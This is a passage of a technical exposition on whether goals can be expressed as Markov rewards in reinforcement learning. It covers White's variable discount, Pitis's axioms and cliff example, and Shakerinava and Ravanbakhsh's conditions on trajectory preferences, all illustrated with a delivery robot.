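With a discount β below 1, the two methods agree. If the robot leaves on step T, the exit reward gives βᵀ⁻¹ and the step charge gives

−(1 + β + … + βᵀ⁻¹) = −1/(1 − β) + (β/(1 − β)) βᵀ⁻¹.

This is the exit reward's return, shifted and multiplied by a positive constant, so both rank lotteries the same way. Discounting, however, changes how the robot ranks lotteries. With β = 0.9, the robot prefers an even chance of leaving after 5 or 15 steps to leaving after 10 for certain (expected returns of 0.44 and 0.39 under the exit reward), whereas the undiscounted step penalty makes the two equally good.

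In 2017 Martha White, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed a single formula for episodic and continuing tasks. She lets the discount depend on the transition, so that a history t₁t₂t₃… has the return

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

A constant γ below 1 gives the ordinary discounted sum. To end an episode, the designer sets γ to 0 for the transition that closes it. Suppose that γ is 1 when the robot makes a delivery or recharges and 0 when it shuts down at night. If Monday's rewards are 3 and 5 for two deliveries and 1 for shutting down, and Tuesday's first reward is 4, the return from Monday morning is 3 + 5 + 1 + 0 × 4 + … = 9. The robot's experience continues without end, but nothing that happens on Tuesday affects Monday's return. If γ were ½ for shutting down, Tuesday's rewards would count half as much as Monday's, and the task would be neither episodic nor continuing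 with a constant discount.

The discount depends on the transition rather than the place because the robot may visit its dock ten times a day to charge. If being at the dock set γ to 0, every charge would end the episode.

When γ is 1 everywhere, the sum may grow without limit, so one has to compare running totals or averages instead. In the table, plan C's running total passes plan B's on step 16 and stays ahead. White's formula is Uzawa's 1968 formula for households, with transitions in place of consumption. It gives designers a convenient way to specify tasks but does not explain why anyone's preferences should have this form.

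### When a reward fits a goal

On one reading, a goal can be "well thought of" as a reward if the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the goal. A stricter reading requires the reward to rank all policies as the goal does. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot most prefers a policy that delivers ten parcels unharmed, then one that delivers seven unharmed, then one that delivers ten but breaks three. A reward of 1 for each delivery and −0.5 for each breakage gives these policies 10, 7 and 8.5. This reward gives the right best policy but ranks the other two in the wrong order. If the robot cannot deliver all ten unharmed, maximizing this reward leads it to break three. Learning programs often stop short of the best policy, so the order of the others also matters in practice.

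Sutton may have meant something looser. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, describes a 2016 essay in which Sutton takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that whether a thermostat has a goal depends on whether an observer finds it useful to understand the thermostat that way. If "well thought of" means "usefully thought of", no theorem can settle the hypothesis, because a reward function may match a goal perfectly but be too complicated to help anyone. This reading still gives a reason to ask how simple the reward is.

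### Two rewards that are always available

Some combinations of readings make the hypothesis true with almost no assumptions. Suppose that a goal is one desired policy, which chooses an action from the current state, and that a reward fits if it makes this policy best. Pay 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the desired policy would take, and 0 otherwise. With a constant discount β < 1, no policy can earn more than

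1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β),

and a policy earns this much only if it takes the desired action in every state it reaches. With β = 0.9, the desired policy earns 10. A policy that departs from it only on the first step earns 9, and one that has a 30 per cent chance of departing on the third step, and never departs otherwise, earns 10 − 0.81 × 0.3 = 9.757.

This action-matching reward is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the solution. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what they want, not how to get it, and warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. The action-matching reward specifies only how to get it. It also ranks other policies badly. If the desired policy picks up a parcel, carries it upstairs and hands it over, a robot that does the first two steps and then throws the parcel down the stairwell earns more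 than one that never moves.

The construction fails for a policy with a memory, such as "charge after every second delivery", because the current state may not include the number of deliveries the robot has made. It also cannot make a coin toss strictly best. If the desired policy tosses a coin to choose between two corridors, a reward of 1 for either corridor makes always going left just as good. No other Markov reward can make the coin toss strictly best, because the average of two values is never above the larger one. This is why Littman worried about varied behaviour.

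Now suppose instead that a goal is a ranking of lotteries over histories that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. As before, each transition t can earn the change that it makes to the utility of the history h so far,

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is h with t added at the end. This reward reproduces the full ranking, so the hypothesis holds trivially, as Bowling and colleagues point out, but at the cost of remembering the whole past.

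If the state is defined as the whole history, a reward that depends on the history depends only on the latest state and action. Requiring the reward to be Markov therefore excludes nothing unless the description of a step is fixed in advance. Defining the state this way also makes learning harder. A history only grows, so the robot never returns to an earlier state and cannot try different actions there and compare the results, as the simplest learning methods do.

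### Asking for a Markov reward

The action-matching reward needs no memory, but it gets only the best policy right. The utility-difference reward gets every comparison right, but it may need unlimited memory. The hypothesis becomes a substantial claim when it promises a Markov reward r(t) that reproduces a whole ranking of lotteries over histories. The designer's utilities for the delivery robot show what this involves. No constant discount fitted them, but White's formula does. Let a delivery earn 8 and halve the weight of everything after it, and let a charge earn −2 and leave later weights unchanged:

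- dd: 8 + ½ × 8 = 12
- dc: 8 + ½ × (−2) = 7
- cd: −2 + 1 × 8 = 6
- cc: −2 + 1 × (−2) = −4

These are exactly her utilities and, as with Epstein's utility, the robot needs no record of the past to choose well.

The altered table, in which dc is worth 14 and everything else stays the same, satisfies the same four axioms. The single steps again fix the rewards at 8 and −2. The discount after a delivery would have to be ½ to make dd worth 12 but −3 to make dc worth 14, so no Markov reward with a discount for each transition can express that goal.

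## Pitis's seven axioms and the cliff example (2019)

In 2019 Pitis, a researcher at the University of Toronto, argued that preferences should take the form of White's formula. He began with a set of utilities that no constant discount can reproduce, then derived a variable multiplier from seven axioms.

### The cliff

An agent walks along a cliff for ever, always in the same direction, on one of three parallel paths. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, and it can never climb back up. The designer gives utility 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path and 50 to staying on the high path. She also rates four routes that end on the low path:

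| Route | Designer's utility | Value with a constant discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on middle, stay one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump to middle and then to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, stay one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

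The last column comes from a model with one reward for each of the five possible steps, and the first five routes determine those rewards. Staying on the low path must earn 10, since 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100. Jumping from middle to low must earn 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10, and jumping from high to middle must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. One step along the middle path must earn 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and one step along the high path must earn 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. With a discount of 0.9, a reward repeated forever is worth ten times its amount, so in this model staying on the middle path forever is worth −20 and staying on the high path forever is worth −30. Both values are wrong, and the middle path should not rank above the high path.

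Another constant discount would not help. For any γ below 1, a step along the middle path must earn 70 − 80γ and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ, a difference of 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, these differences, discounted, sum to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10. So under any constant discount the middle path is worth 10 more than the high path, whereas the designer values it at 50 less.

Her utilities don't look irrational. Either they contain a contradiction that isn't obvious, or a constant discount factor is too restrictive to represent them. The axioms are a way to find out which.

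### Why prospects?

Pitis wanted strict preference to be asymmetric, so that A ≻ B and B ≻ A never both hold. He doubted that rankings of finished histories are asymmetric, since a person may rank the robot's lucky escape on the stairs above a cautious history because the outcome was better, and below it because the decision was worse. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) extended the doubt to the independence axiom, because people often judge a history partly by what could have happened.

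Ranking policies alone has a different problem, because which policy is better can depend on where the robot starts. For example, the robot may start in either of two unconnected buildings, with one policy better in the first and another better in the second.

Pitis therefore ranks *prospects*. A prospect (s, Π) is the random process that results when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy Π, which may be stochastic and history-dependent. All the randomness in a prospect is still unresolved, and in that respect it resembles a temporal lottery of Kreps and Porteus.

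The ranking makes sense only if preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on how the agent reached s. Pitis calls this assumption *Markov preference*. Someone who wants parcels to go alternately to the east and west wings violates it, because her ranking of plans for a robot at the depot depends on which wing got the last parcel. One can restrict the theory to the first moment, when there is no history yet, or treat the assumption as a limit on the agent's design. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, fits the second description because it chose its moves without a memory.

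Pitis also shows how to build states that satisfy the assumption. Two histories share an internal state if they end in the same state and the designer's preference between any two policies for continuing is the same after both. In the example of the two wings, the depot splits into two internal states, "east is next" and "west is next". Pitis's example of an agent built this way is DRQN, a 2015 version of DQN with a recurrent connection that carries information from step to step.

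Anyone can build such classes, so Markov preference by itself excludes few goals. But the agent may need infinitely many internal states, even in a small building. In the worst case, every history has its own class, and the agent must remember everything.

### The seven axioms

The axioms apply to lotteries A, B and C over prospects. T(s, a) is the lottery over next states after action a in state s, and aΠ is the policy that takes action a and then follows Π.

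1. *Asymmetry*: if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A.
2. *Negative transitivity*: if neither A ≻ B nor B ≻ C, then not A ≻ C.
3. *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every p above 0 and up to 1.
4. *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of them is worse than B.
5. *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions*: if Π and Ω generate identical random processes from s, then (s, Π) ~ (s, Ω).
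6. *Dynamic consistency*: (s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).
7. *Horizon continuity*: as n grows, the utility of following Π for n steps and Ω from then on approaches the utility of following Π for ever.

The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, rewritten for strict preference. If A ≽ B means "not B ≻ A", then asymmetry becomes completeness and negative transitivity becomes transitivity. Together the four axioms give each prospect a utility U(s, Π), unique up to a shift and positive rescaling. Pitis does not argue for them at length. He justifies adding further axioms by citing a 2018 result of Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which he takes to mean that, without strong assumptions about preferences, we can infer little about a person's future behaviour from her past behaviour.

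Under Axiom 5, preferences don't depend on instructions that the agent never gets to carry out. If the robot stands at the depot and its next action is to go to the lift, it doesn't matter what its policy would have done at that moment in the basement. U(s, aΠ) therefore has a definite value, whatever the policy prescribes for other states on the first step. The axiom also excludes a counterexample from Abel and colleagues, a goal that accepts only policies that take a particular action in a state they never reach. Bowling and colleagues exclude that goal too, because they compare policies only by the histories that result. In 2023 Pitis no longer listed the axiom separately, because two policies that generate the same process then counted as the same prospect.

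Most people will accept the axiom for a misplaced instruction in the basement, but it is harder to accept when the instruction is "stop if a child runs in front of you" and no child ever enters the building. A designer may still prefer the robot that would stop. The axiom requires her to be indifferent if the probability of a child is exactly zero, but not if it is tiny.

Axiom 6 relates two comparisons within one ranking, the second made after the action but before its result is known. It therefore allows a plan to be better overall when the robot sets off for the lift, yet worse if the lift turns out to be broken. Pitis likens the axiom to Koopmans' stationarity. It becomes consistency over time when combined with Markov preference, which means that the agent uses the same ranking before and after the step.

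Axiom 7 is Pitis's version of impatience. It resembles Sobel's countable transitivity, and Bowling and colleagues call it by that name. Like Sobel's condition, it excludes the preferences of a designer who wants one delivery and does not care when. It also excludes preferences based on long-run averages. If the robot follows Π for a million steps and Ω ever after, its long-run average is that of Ω, and delaying the switch further never brings the average closer to that of Π.

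### The reward and the multiplier

For a fixed state s and action a, we can score each policy Π by U(s, aΠ), the utility of taking a and then following Π, or by the expected value of U(s′, Π), where s′ is the random next state. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank all policies in the same order.

Because a policy may use randomness, the agent can also mix two policies by tossing a coin and following one or the other. As in Epstein's argument for consumption, the two numbers are therefore utilities for one ranking of lotteries and differ only by a shift, which Pitis calls R(s, a), and a positive scale, Γ(s, a):

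U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)].

The proof uses only the first six axioms.

The cliff fits this formula. In the supplement to his paper, Pitis gives one set of numbers that reproduces all seven utilities:

| Step | Reward with constant discount 0.9 | Pitis's R | Pitis's Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on low | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
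| Stay on middle | −2 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Stay on high | −3 | 25 | 0.5 |

The values in the last two rows are uniquely determined. Staying on the high path turns a continuation worth 70 into one worth 60, and leaves one worth 50 unchanged. This halves the difference from 20 to 10, so Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. The same reasoning gives Γ = 0.875 and R = 0 for the middle path. If the agent delays its descent by n steps, its utility is 50 + 20 × 0.5ⁿ on the high path and 80 × 0.875ⁿ on the middle path. The middle path is better for delays of up to three steps (53.6 against 52.5 at three), and the high path is better from four steps on (51.3 against 46.9 at four). With a constant discount, the middle path would keep its 10-unit lead however long the agent delayed.

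With these numbers, the cliff satisfies all seven axioms. Every MDP with a constant discount below 1 also satisfies them, so a designer who accepts the axioms may use a constant discount but doesn't have to.

### Multipliers above 1

The derivation allows Γ to be 1 or greater. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), White limited the discount to values from 0 to 1. Epstein's proof of the same limit assumed that utility is bounded over all infinite streams, however often they repeat a step.

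Pitis answers that some of those streams cannot occur. A chess player never has to evaluate a game in which White plays the opening move e4 on every turn, because the pawn can make that move only once. A multiplier of 2 is harmless if the event it applies to can happen at most once.

Even a step that can repeat may have a multiplier above 1 if the agent is unlikely to repeat it for long. In Pitis's example, the agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, from where it jumps to the low path (worth 80). Let staying on the high path have R = 25 and Γ = 1.2. The prospect X of always trying to stay is then worth

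U(X) = 25 + 1.2 × (½U(X) + ½ × 80),

which gives U(X) = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an unbounded sum, but this has probability 0. What matters is the multiplier times the chance of staying, 1.2 × ½ = 0.6. At Γ = 2 this product would reach 1, and X would have no finite value.

Horizon continuity keeps such products in check. Take a model with finitely many states, and for a policy π that depends only on the current state, let M be the table of multipliers times transition probabilities. The entries of Mⁿ are expected products of n successive multipliers. Write u(π) for the list of the policy's utilities from each state. Applying the formula n times shows that following π for n steps and then Ω differs from following π for ever by

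Mⁿ(u(Ω) − u(π)).

By Axiom 7, this difference shrinks to 0 for every Ω. If the lists u(Ω) − u(π) span all directions, then Mⁿ must also shrink to 0, which is exactly what it means here for the agent to discount in the long run. Pitis assumes only that the lists u(Ω) span all directions, which is slightly too weak to guarantee this. For example, with a single state and a single policy worth 5, R = −5 and Γ = 2 satisfy the formula, since −5 + 2 × 5 = 5, but the powers of 2 grow.

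In practice Γ is hard to specify because it depends on how long a step lasts, and small errors have large effects. Raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991, for example, increases the value of a steady reward by 11 per cent. Pitis suggests instead asking people for the expected number of future visits to each state, weighted by the multipliers. The agent that trips makes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 weighted visits to the high path. These visits contribute 2.5 × 25 = 62.5 to its utility, and what happens after the fall contributes the other 120.

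### The optimizing MDP

A constant discount can still get the best behaviour right. Suppose that an optimal policy exists, and let U*(s) be its utility from s and U*(s, a) the utility of taking a first and then behaving optimally. Choose any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and set

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Under this reward, the optimal policy has value U*(s) in every state. Taking any action a and then acting optimally has value U*(s, a), which is at most U*(s), so the policy is also optimal in the new model. Pitis calls this model the *optimizing MDP* and proves that it is unique for each γ. The constant-discount rewards for the cliff come from the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9.

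With γ = 0, the reward for each action is U*(s, a), so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward acts optimally. Like the action-matching reward, this reward already encodes the optimal policy.

The match ends with policies that depart from the optimum more than once. Let a policy's regret be the amount by which it falls short of the best policy from the same state. In the optimizing MDP, staying on the high path for ever has a regret of 70 − (−30) = 100, and so does staying on the middle path, since 80 − (−20) = 100. Their regrets in the designer's utilities are 20 and 80. Pitis derives the exact relation between a policy's value and its utility, which for a policy that stays in one state is

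utility = value − (Γ − γ)/(1 − Γ) × regret in the model.

This gives −30 + 0.8 × 100 = 50 for the high path and −20 + 0.2 × 100 = 0 for the middle path. The error is proportional to a policy's regret, but the rate differs between policies, so the order of the policies can change. The model underrates policies whose multipliers are all below γ, and overrates the policy in the formula if its Γ is above γ.

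These errors matter in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. By Pitis's theorem, some reward with a constant discount explains any optimal behaviour that satisfies the axioms. Suppose an observer sees a person on the high path always jump straight down to the low one, and knows how much worse each single departure from this behaviour would be. The observer infers the rewards for γ = 0.9 and gives them to a robot. Then a rockfall closes the low path. Under Pitis's numbers, staying on the high path is worth 50 to the person and moving to the middle path for ever is worth −2, so she would stay. The robot values these options at −30 and −20, so it jumps to the middle path and cannot climb back.

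More observation of optimal behaviour would not prevent this, because every constant γ fits that behaviour equally well. The observer needs to see what the person does when the best option is unavailable. Pitis proposes that inverse reinforcement learning estimate both R and Γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly warn that a reward function alone may be inadequate unless the person's preferences meet stricter conditions. As an alternative, Pitis suggests letting the agent choose among goals first and then use a separate constant-discount model for each, on the theory that people can rank goals more reliably than detailed courses of action.

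### Comparisons that nobody faces

An agent on the high path chooses only between policies that start there, yet the first four axioms require it to rank being on the high path with one policy against being on the low path with another, and to rank lotteries over such prospects. Pitis had objected to lotteries over streams because no agent ever chooses between them. He concedes that actual preferences over prospects are difficult to express.

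His reply borrows the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in 1953. Pitis imagines the agent choosing among lotteries over prospects from a state before the start. He adds that a designer is nearly in this position, since she can set the agent's memory to anything before she switches it on, and may not know which hardware settings correspond to which histories. This makes the choice between internal states fairly realistic, but not the choice between states of the outside world, which, as Pitis says, she does not control.

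These comparisons affect only some of the multipliers. If we double the utility of every prospect that starts on the high path, no choice that the agent can face on Pitis's original cliff changes. The multiplier for staying on the high path is still 0.5, because the doubling affects both sides of the formula, but the multiplier for jumping to the middle path rises from 0.9 to 1.8. A multiplier above 1 between two different states may therefore reflect only how someone answered a hypothetical question. The case against a constant discount is safer, because it rests on the multipliers for staying on the high and middle paths, which real choices determine.

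When a step has a random result, real choices also reveal how states compare. An agent that may trip has to weigh a better plan for the high path against a better plan for the middle path before it knows where it will end up. Axiom 6 requires the agent to make this trade-off at the same rate whichever step led to the uncertainty. This is a substantial condition, and it can fail for an agent whose history matters. Pitis therefore gave up the veil in 2023 for agents that combine goals with different discounts.

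Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh object to the complexity of Pitis's framework. Pitis works with pairs of states and policies, which form a large continuous space, whereas they work with finite histories, which can be listed one by one if the world is countable. Pitis also needs two axioms and an assumption where they need one axiom. Their approach is simpler, but whoever ranks finished histories must first decide whether a lucky escape on the stairs counts as a good history or a bad one.

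## Three conditions on trajectories and the rewards they imply (2022)

Each of Pitis's prospects contains a whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead used histories, which they call trajectories. They give three increasingly strong conditions on a ranking of lotteries over trajectories and derive the form of reward that each implies.

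The agent moves through a controlled Markov process, which is a Markov decision process without the rewards. A transition t consists of a state, an action and the next state. A history is a finite chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. For a lottery M over histories, t·M is the lottery that puts t in front of every history in M. The agent's ranking of these lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Pitis's axiom about instructions that the agent never carries out is unnecessary here because a history contains only what happened.

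In their conference slides, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the conditions with a process of six transitions. Two routes, t₁t₃ and t₂t₄, lead from the start to the same state, where the agent takes either t₅ or t₆. For the delivery robot, the routes could be the lift and the corridor (t₁t₃) or the ramp and the courtyard (t₂t₄). Both end at the front office, where the robot hands the parcel to its recipient (t₅) or leaves it on the counter (t₆).

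### Memorylessness

A ranking is memoryless if, for every transition t and all lotteries M and N that can follow it,

t·M ≽ t·N if and only if M ≽ N.

Applying this one transition at a time extends it to whole histories prepended to M and N. In the example process, t₁t₃t₅ ≽ t₁t₃t₆ exactly when t₅ ≽ t₆. If the designer prefers handing the parcel over when she considers that step alone, she must also prefer it whether the robot came by the lift or the ramp.

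The theorem is that a ranking satisfying the four axioms is memoryless if and only if it has a utility with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0.

Here m(t) is the multiplier that White writes as γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a process with such rewards and multipliers an *affine-reward MDP*, because each step rescales and shifts the utility of what follows.

The proof uses the same argument as Epstein's and Pitis's. By memorylessness, u(h) and u(t·h) rank the lotteries that can follow t in the same way, so u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h) for some shift r(t) and positive scale m(t). Setting h = ε, where u(ε) = 0, gives r(t) = u(t), so the reward for a transition is the utility of that transition alone. The converse holds because multiplying utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order.

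Pitis's multiplier depends only on the state and the action, while m(t) can also depend on what happens next. Suppose the robot calls the lift, and the multiplier is 1 if the lift comes and ½ if it is out of order. If both results are equally likely, the designer would give up 1 unit in the plan for a working lift to gain 2 units in the plan for a broken one. Pitis's axiom of dynamic consistency rules out a multiplier that depends on the result in this way.

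The formula saves the designer a great deal of work. With two transitions, c (charge) and d (deliver), she has only four numbers to find instead of one for every history, and she can choose one of them freely to set the unit. Let r(d) = 8. Three break-even questions supply the rest:

- She finds the empty history as good as a 20 per cent chance of d and an 80 per cent chance of c. So 0 = 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 r(c), and r(c) = −2.
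- She finds d as good as a two-thirds chance of dd, with ε otherwise. So dd is worth 12, and m(d) = ½.
- She finds cd as good as a three-quarters chance of d, with ε otherwise. So cd is worth 6, and m(c) = 1.

These are the rewards and multipliers that reproduced her original table under White's formula, so the table passes the test.

Suppose u(dc) is 9 instead of 7 and the other values stay the same. At the start, a charge is worse than no charge (−2 against 0), but after a delivery it is better (9 against 8). Memorylessness rules out this reversal, so no choice of reward and multiplier for each transition can reproduce the new table. The preference is still reasonable, since a robot may start with a full battery and need a charge only after carrying a parcel across the building.

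A smaller change can break the condition without reversing the order of any two histories. If dc is worth 7.5, the designer still prefers a delivery to doing nothing, and doing nothing to a charge, both at the start and after a delivery. But a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of d and an 85 per cent chance of c is worth −0.5 at the start, which is worse than doing nothing. After a delivery, the same gamble brings the total to about 8.2, which is better than stopping at 8. The condition therefore has to cover lotteries as well as single histories.

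The designer can repair the table with dc at 9 by distinguishing charges by battery level. A transition includes the state, so charging a full battery and charging a low one can count as different transitions, with rewards of −2 and 2. Then dc is worth 8 + ½ × 2 = 9, and the ranking is memoryless again.

### Additivity

The usual objective in reinforcement learning has no separate multiplier for each transition. To get the plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with *additivity*. For all histories h and k, all lotteries M, N, J and K, and every probability p,

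p(h·M) + (1−p)J ≽ p(h·N) + (1−p)K if and only if p(k·M) + (1−p)J ≽ p(k·N) + (1−p)K.

The designer weighs the advantage of M over N against the advantage of K over J. Additivity requires the result to be the same whether M and N come after h or after k.

In the example process, additivity implies that if t₁t₃ ≽ t₂t₄ and t₅ ≽ t₆, then t₁t₃t₅ ≽ t₂t₄t₆. A better route followed by a better ending must be at least as good as a worse route followed by a worse ending. Memorylessness does not guarantee this. Suppose that t₁t₃ is worth 10 and halves the weight of what follows, while t₂t₄ is worth 9 and leaves that weight unchanged. If t₅ is worth 7 and t₆ is worth 5, then t₁t₃t₅ is worth 13.5 and t₂t₄t₆ is worth 14, which violates additivity.

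The theorem is that the four axioms and additivity hold if and only if the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. Additivity with p = 1 and k = ε is just memorylessness, so the earlier formula applies, and what remains is to show that m(t) = 1. Putting t in front of M and N multiplies the difference in their utilities by m(t). The two comparisons in the axiom therefore set

p × m(t) × (u(M) − u(N)) and p × (u(M) − u(N))

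against the same quantity, (1−p)(u(K) − u(J)). If m(t) were different from 1, one could choose p, J and K so that this quantity fell between the two, and the comparisons would disagree.

The designer's original table contains such a disagreement, because m(d) = ½. Let M = d, N = ε, J = ε and K = cd, with p = ½. With nothing in front of M and N, she prefers a fair coin between d and ε, worth 4, to one between ε and cd, worth 3. With a delivery in front of M and N only, the first coin is between dd and ε, worth 6, and the second is between d and cd, worth 7, so she prefers the second.

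Hardly anyone could tell by introspection whether they would avoid this pattern. The axiom involves two openings, four lotteries and a probability, and it compares gambles whose prizes may also be gambles. Most people can form an opinion about whether a person should rank lotteries transitively, but they are unlikely to have one about additivity until somebody explains it in plainer terms.

Bowling and colleagues, who treat memorylessness and additivity as cases of a single axiom, give a translation that is much easier to judge. Take any two histories, each with an even chance of occurring, and a transition t that must come before one of them. Additivity requires indifference about which one it comes before:

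½(t·h) + ½k ~ ½(t·k) + ½h.

The agent has a 50 per cent chance of going through t under both options, so they differ only in whether h or k is delayed. An additive agent does not mind which of them is delayed, even if one is far better than the other.

With t = d, h = d and k = ε, the condition becomes ½dd + ½ε ~ d, so an even chance of two deliveries or none must be as good as one delivery for certain. Additivity is a strong requirement because it rules out any designer who values a second delivery less than the first, or who prefers the certainty of one delivery. A designer who values each delivery equally, whatever else happens, will accept it.

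On Sutton's hypothesis, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that a Markov decision process can model any task that corresponds to a ranking satisfying the four axioms and additivity.

### Path-obliviousness

Their strongest condition suits an agent that cares only about reaching a goal. A ranking is *path-oblivious* if two histories that start in the same state and end in the same state are always equally good. Together with additivity, this implies that there is a function φ of states, which they call a potential, such that

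u(h) = φ(end of h) − φ(start of h).

The proof is short if the agent can reach every state from some state s₀. Let the potential φ(s) be the utility of any history from s₀ to s, since all such histories are equally good. If t leads from s to s′, additivity gives φ(s′) = φ(s) + r(t), so the reward for t is φ(s′) − φ(s). The rewards along a history therefore sum to the potential of its last state minus that of its first.

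Suppose that the potential is 0 when the parcel is in the storeroom, 4 when it is in the lobby and 10 when it is on the right desk. Moving it from the storeroom to the lobby earns a reward of 4, moving it on to the desk earns 6, and taking it back to the lobby earns −6. A robot cannot gain reward by repeatedly carrying the same parcel in and out of the office, because every round trip earns 0. If the robot instead earned 6 for each arrival at the desk and lost nothing for leaving, a plain sum of rewards would grow with every trip.

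Wasted time is also not penalized. A robot that circles the building a hundred times before delivering gets the same reward of 10 as one that goes straight there. A designer who cares about speed must either give up the condition or add a clock to the state. Breakages are less of a problem, because a broken vase is still broken at the end, so the potential can account for it.

The example process has four complete histories, which form six pairs, and it shows how many of the preferences between them each condition determines. Suppose the designer prefers t₅ to t₆ and, in every column but the last, t₁t₃ to t₂t₄. The table gives one possible assignment of utilities for each condition, and the four axioms hold throughout.

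| History | Four axioms only | Memorylessness | Additivity | Additivity and path-obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁t₃t₅ | 13.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 17 |
| t₁t₃t₆ | 12.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 15 |
| t₂t₄t₅ | 14 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| t₂t₄t₆ | 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Pairs settled | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The four axioms alone allow the designer to prefer handing the parcel over after the lift route but leaving it on the counter after the ramp route. Memorylessness settles the two pairs that differ only in the ending. Additivity settles three more and leaves open only t₁t₃t₆ against t₂t₄t₅, where the better route has the worse ending. She can decide that pair by comparing shorter histories. An even chance of t₁t₃ or t₆ is worth 7.5 and an even chance of t₂t₄ or t₅ is worth 8, so t₂t₄t₅ is better. Under path-obliviousness the two routes are equally good, so only the ending matters.

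### Optimal policies without a memory

Under memorylessness, as with Epstein's utility, the past never affects which continuation is best. So if an optimal policy behaves differently on two visits to the same state, the agent can use either behaviour on both visits without doing worse. It can therefore choose one action for each state, regardless of how it got there. If the task has a fixed number of steps, the state must include the number of steps left, since a trip to the far wing is worth starting only when there is time to finish it.

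The theorem covers only finite histories, so an endless task needs one more assumption. The expected utility of a policy's first n steps must approach a limit as n grows, which becomes the policy's utility. Under the designer's original utilities, a robot that always delivers gets 8, 12, 14, 15 and so on, approaching 16. One that alternates deliveries and charges, starting with a delivery, approaches 14. One that always charges loses 2 at every step, so its utility has no finite limit. If all multipliers are 1 and the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the totals alternate between 1 and 0, so they have no limit either. Bowling and colleagues avoid limits by calling one policy at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every sufficiently long horizon, much as the overtaking criterion does for streams.

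Even if every policy's return has a limit, there may be no best policy. Suppose waiting has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1.1, and delivering has a reward of 8 and ends the task. Delivering after n waits is worth 8 × 1.1ⁿ, so delivering one step later is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0. Memorylessness allows this case because it requires only that multipliers be positive.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that the problem disappears in a finite process if every multiplier is below 1. Some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is then optimal from every starting state. They prove this for utilities made up of several numbers in order of priority, and the ordinary case of a single number follows. Their version of memorylessness also allows a multiplier of 0, for events after which nothing matters.

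*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries does not guarantee an optimal policy. For example, a designer might want the robot to use the corridor as often as possible without becoming completely predictable. She prefers a higher chance of the corridor to a lower one, such as 99.9 per cent to 99, but ranks certainty last. For every policy, there is then a better one. The paper also shows that adding a condition called consistency, a slightly weaker form of independence, guarantees a deterministic optimal policy. Without memorylessness, however, that policy may have to depend on the whole history.

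### A discount as a chance of stopping

A designer whose preferences satisfy additivity can still arrive at a discounted sum if her task may end at any moment. This is the most common objective in reinforcement learning, though additivity seems to exclude it. A 10 per cent chance of stopping after each step corresponds to γ = 0.9. The agent then takes ten steps on average and has less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching the 23rd.

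On this reading, the discount describes the environment. If engineers halve the robot's chance of stopping to 5 per cent, γ should rise from 0.9 to 0.95, and a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 20 instead of 10. If the discount expressed impatience, a more reliable robot would be no reason to change it.

The reading also works for multipliers that vary from step to step, provided none exceeds 1. Suppose the robot breaks down after half of its deliveries and never after a charge. If every delivery is worth 8 and every charge −2, with no discount, delivering twice is worth 8 + ½ × 8 = 12, delivering and then charging is worth 7, and charging and then delivering is worth 6. These values match the original table, although this designer is additive.

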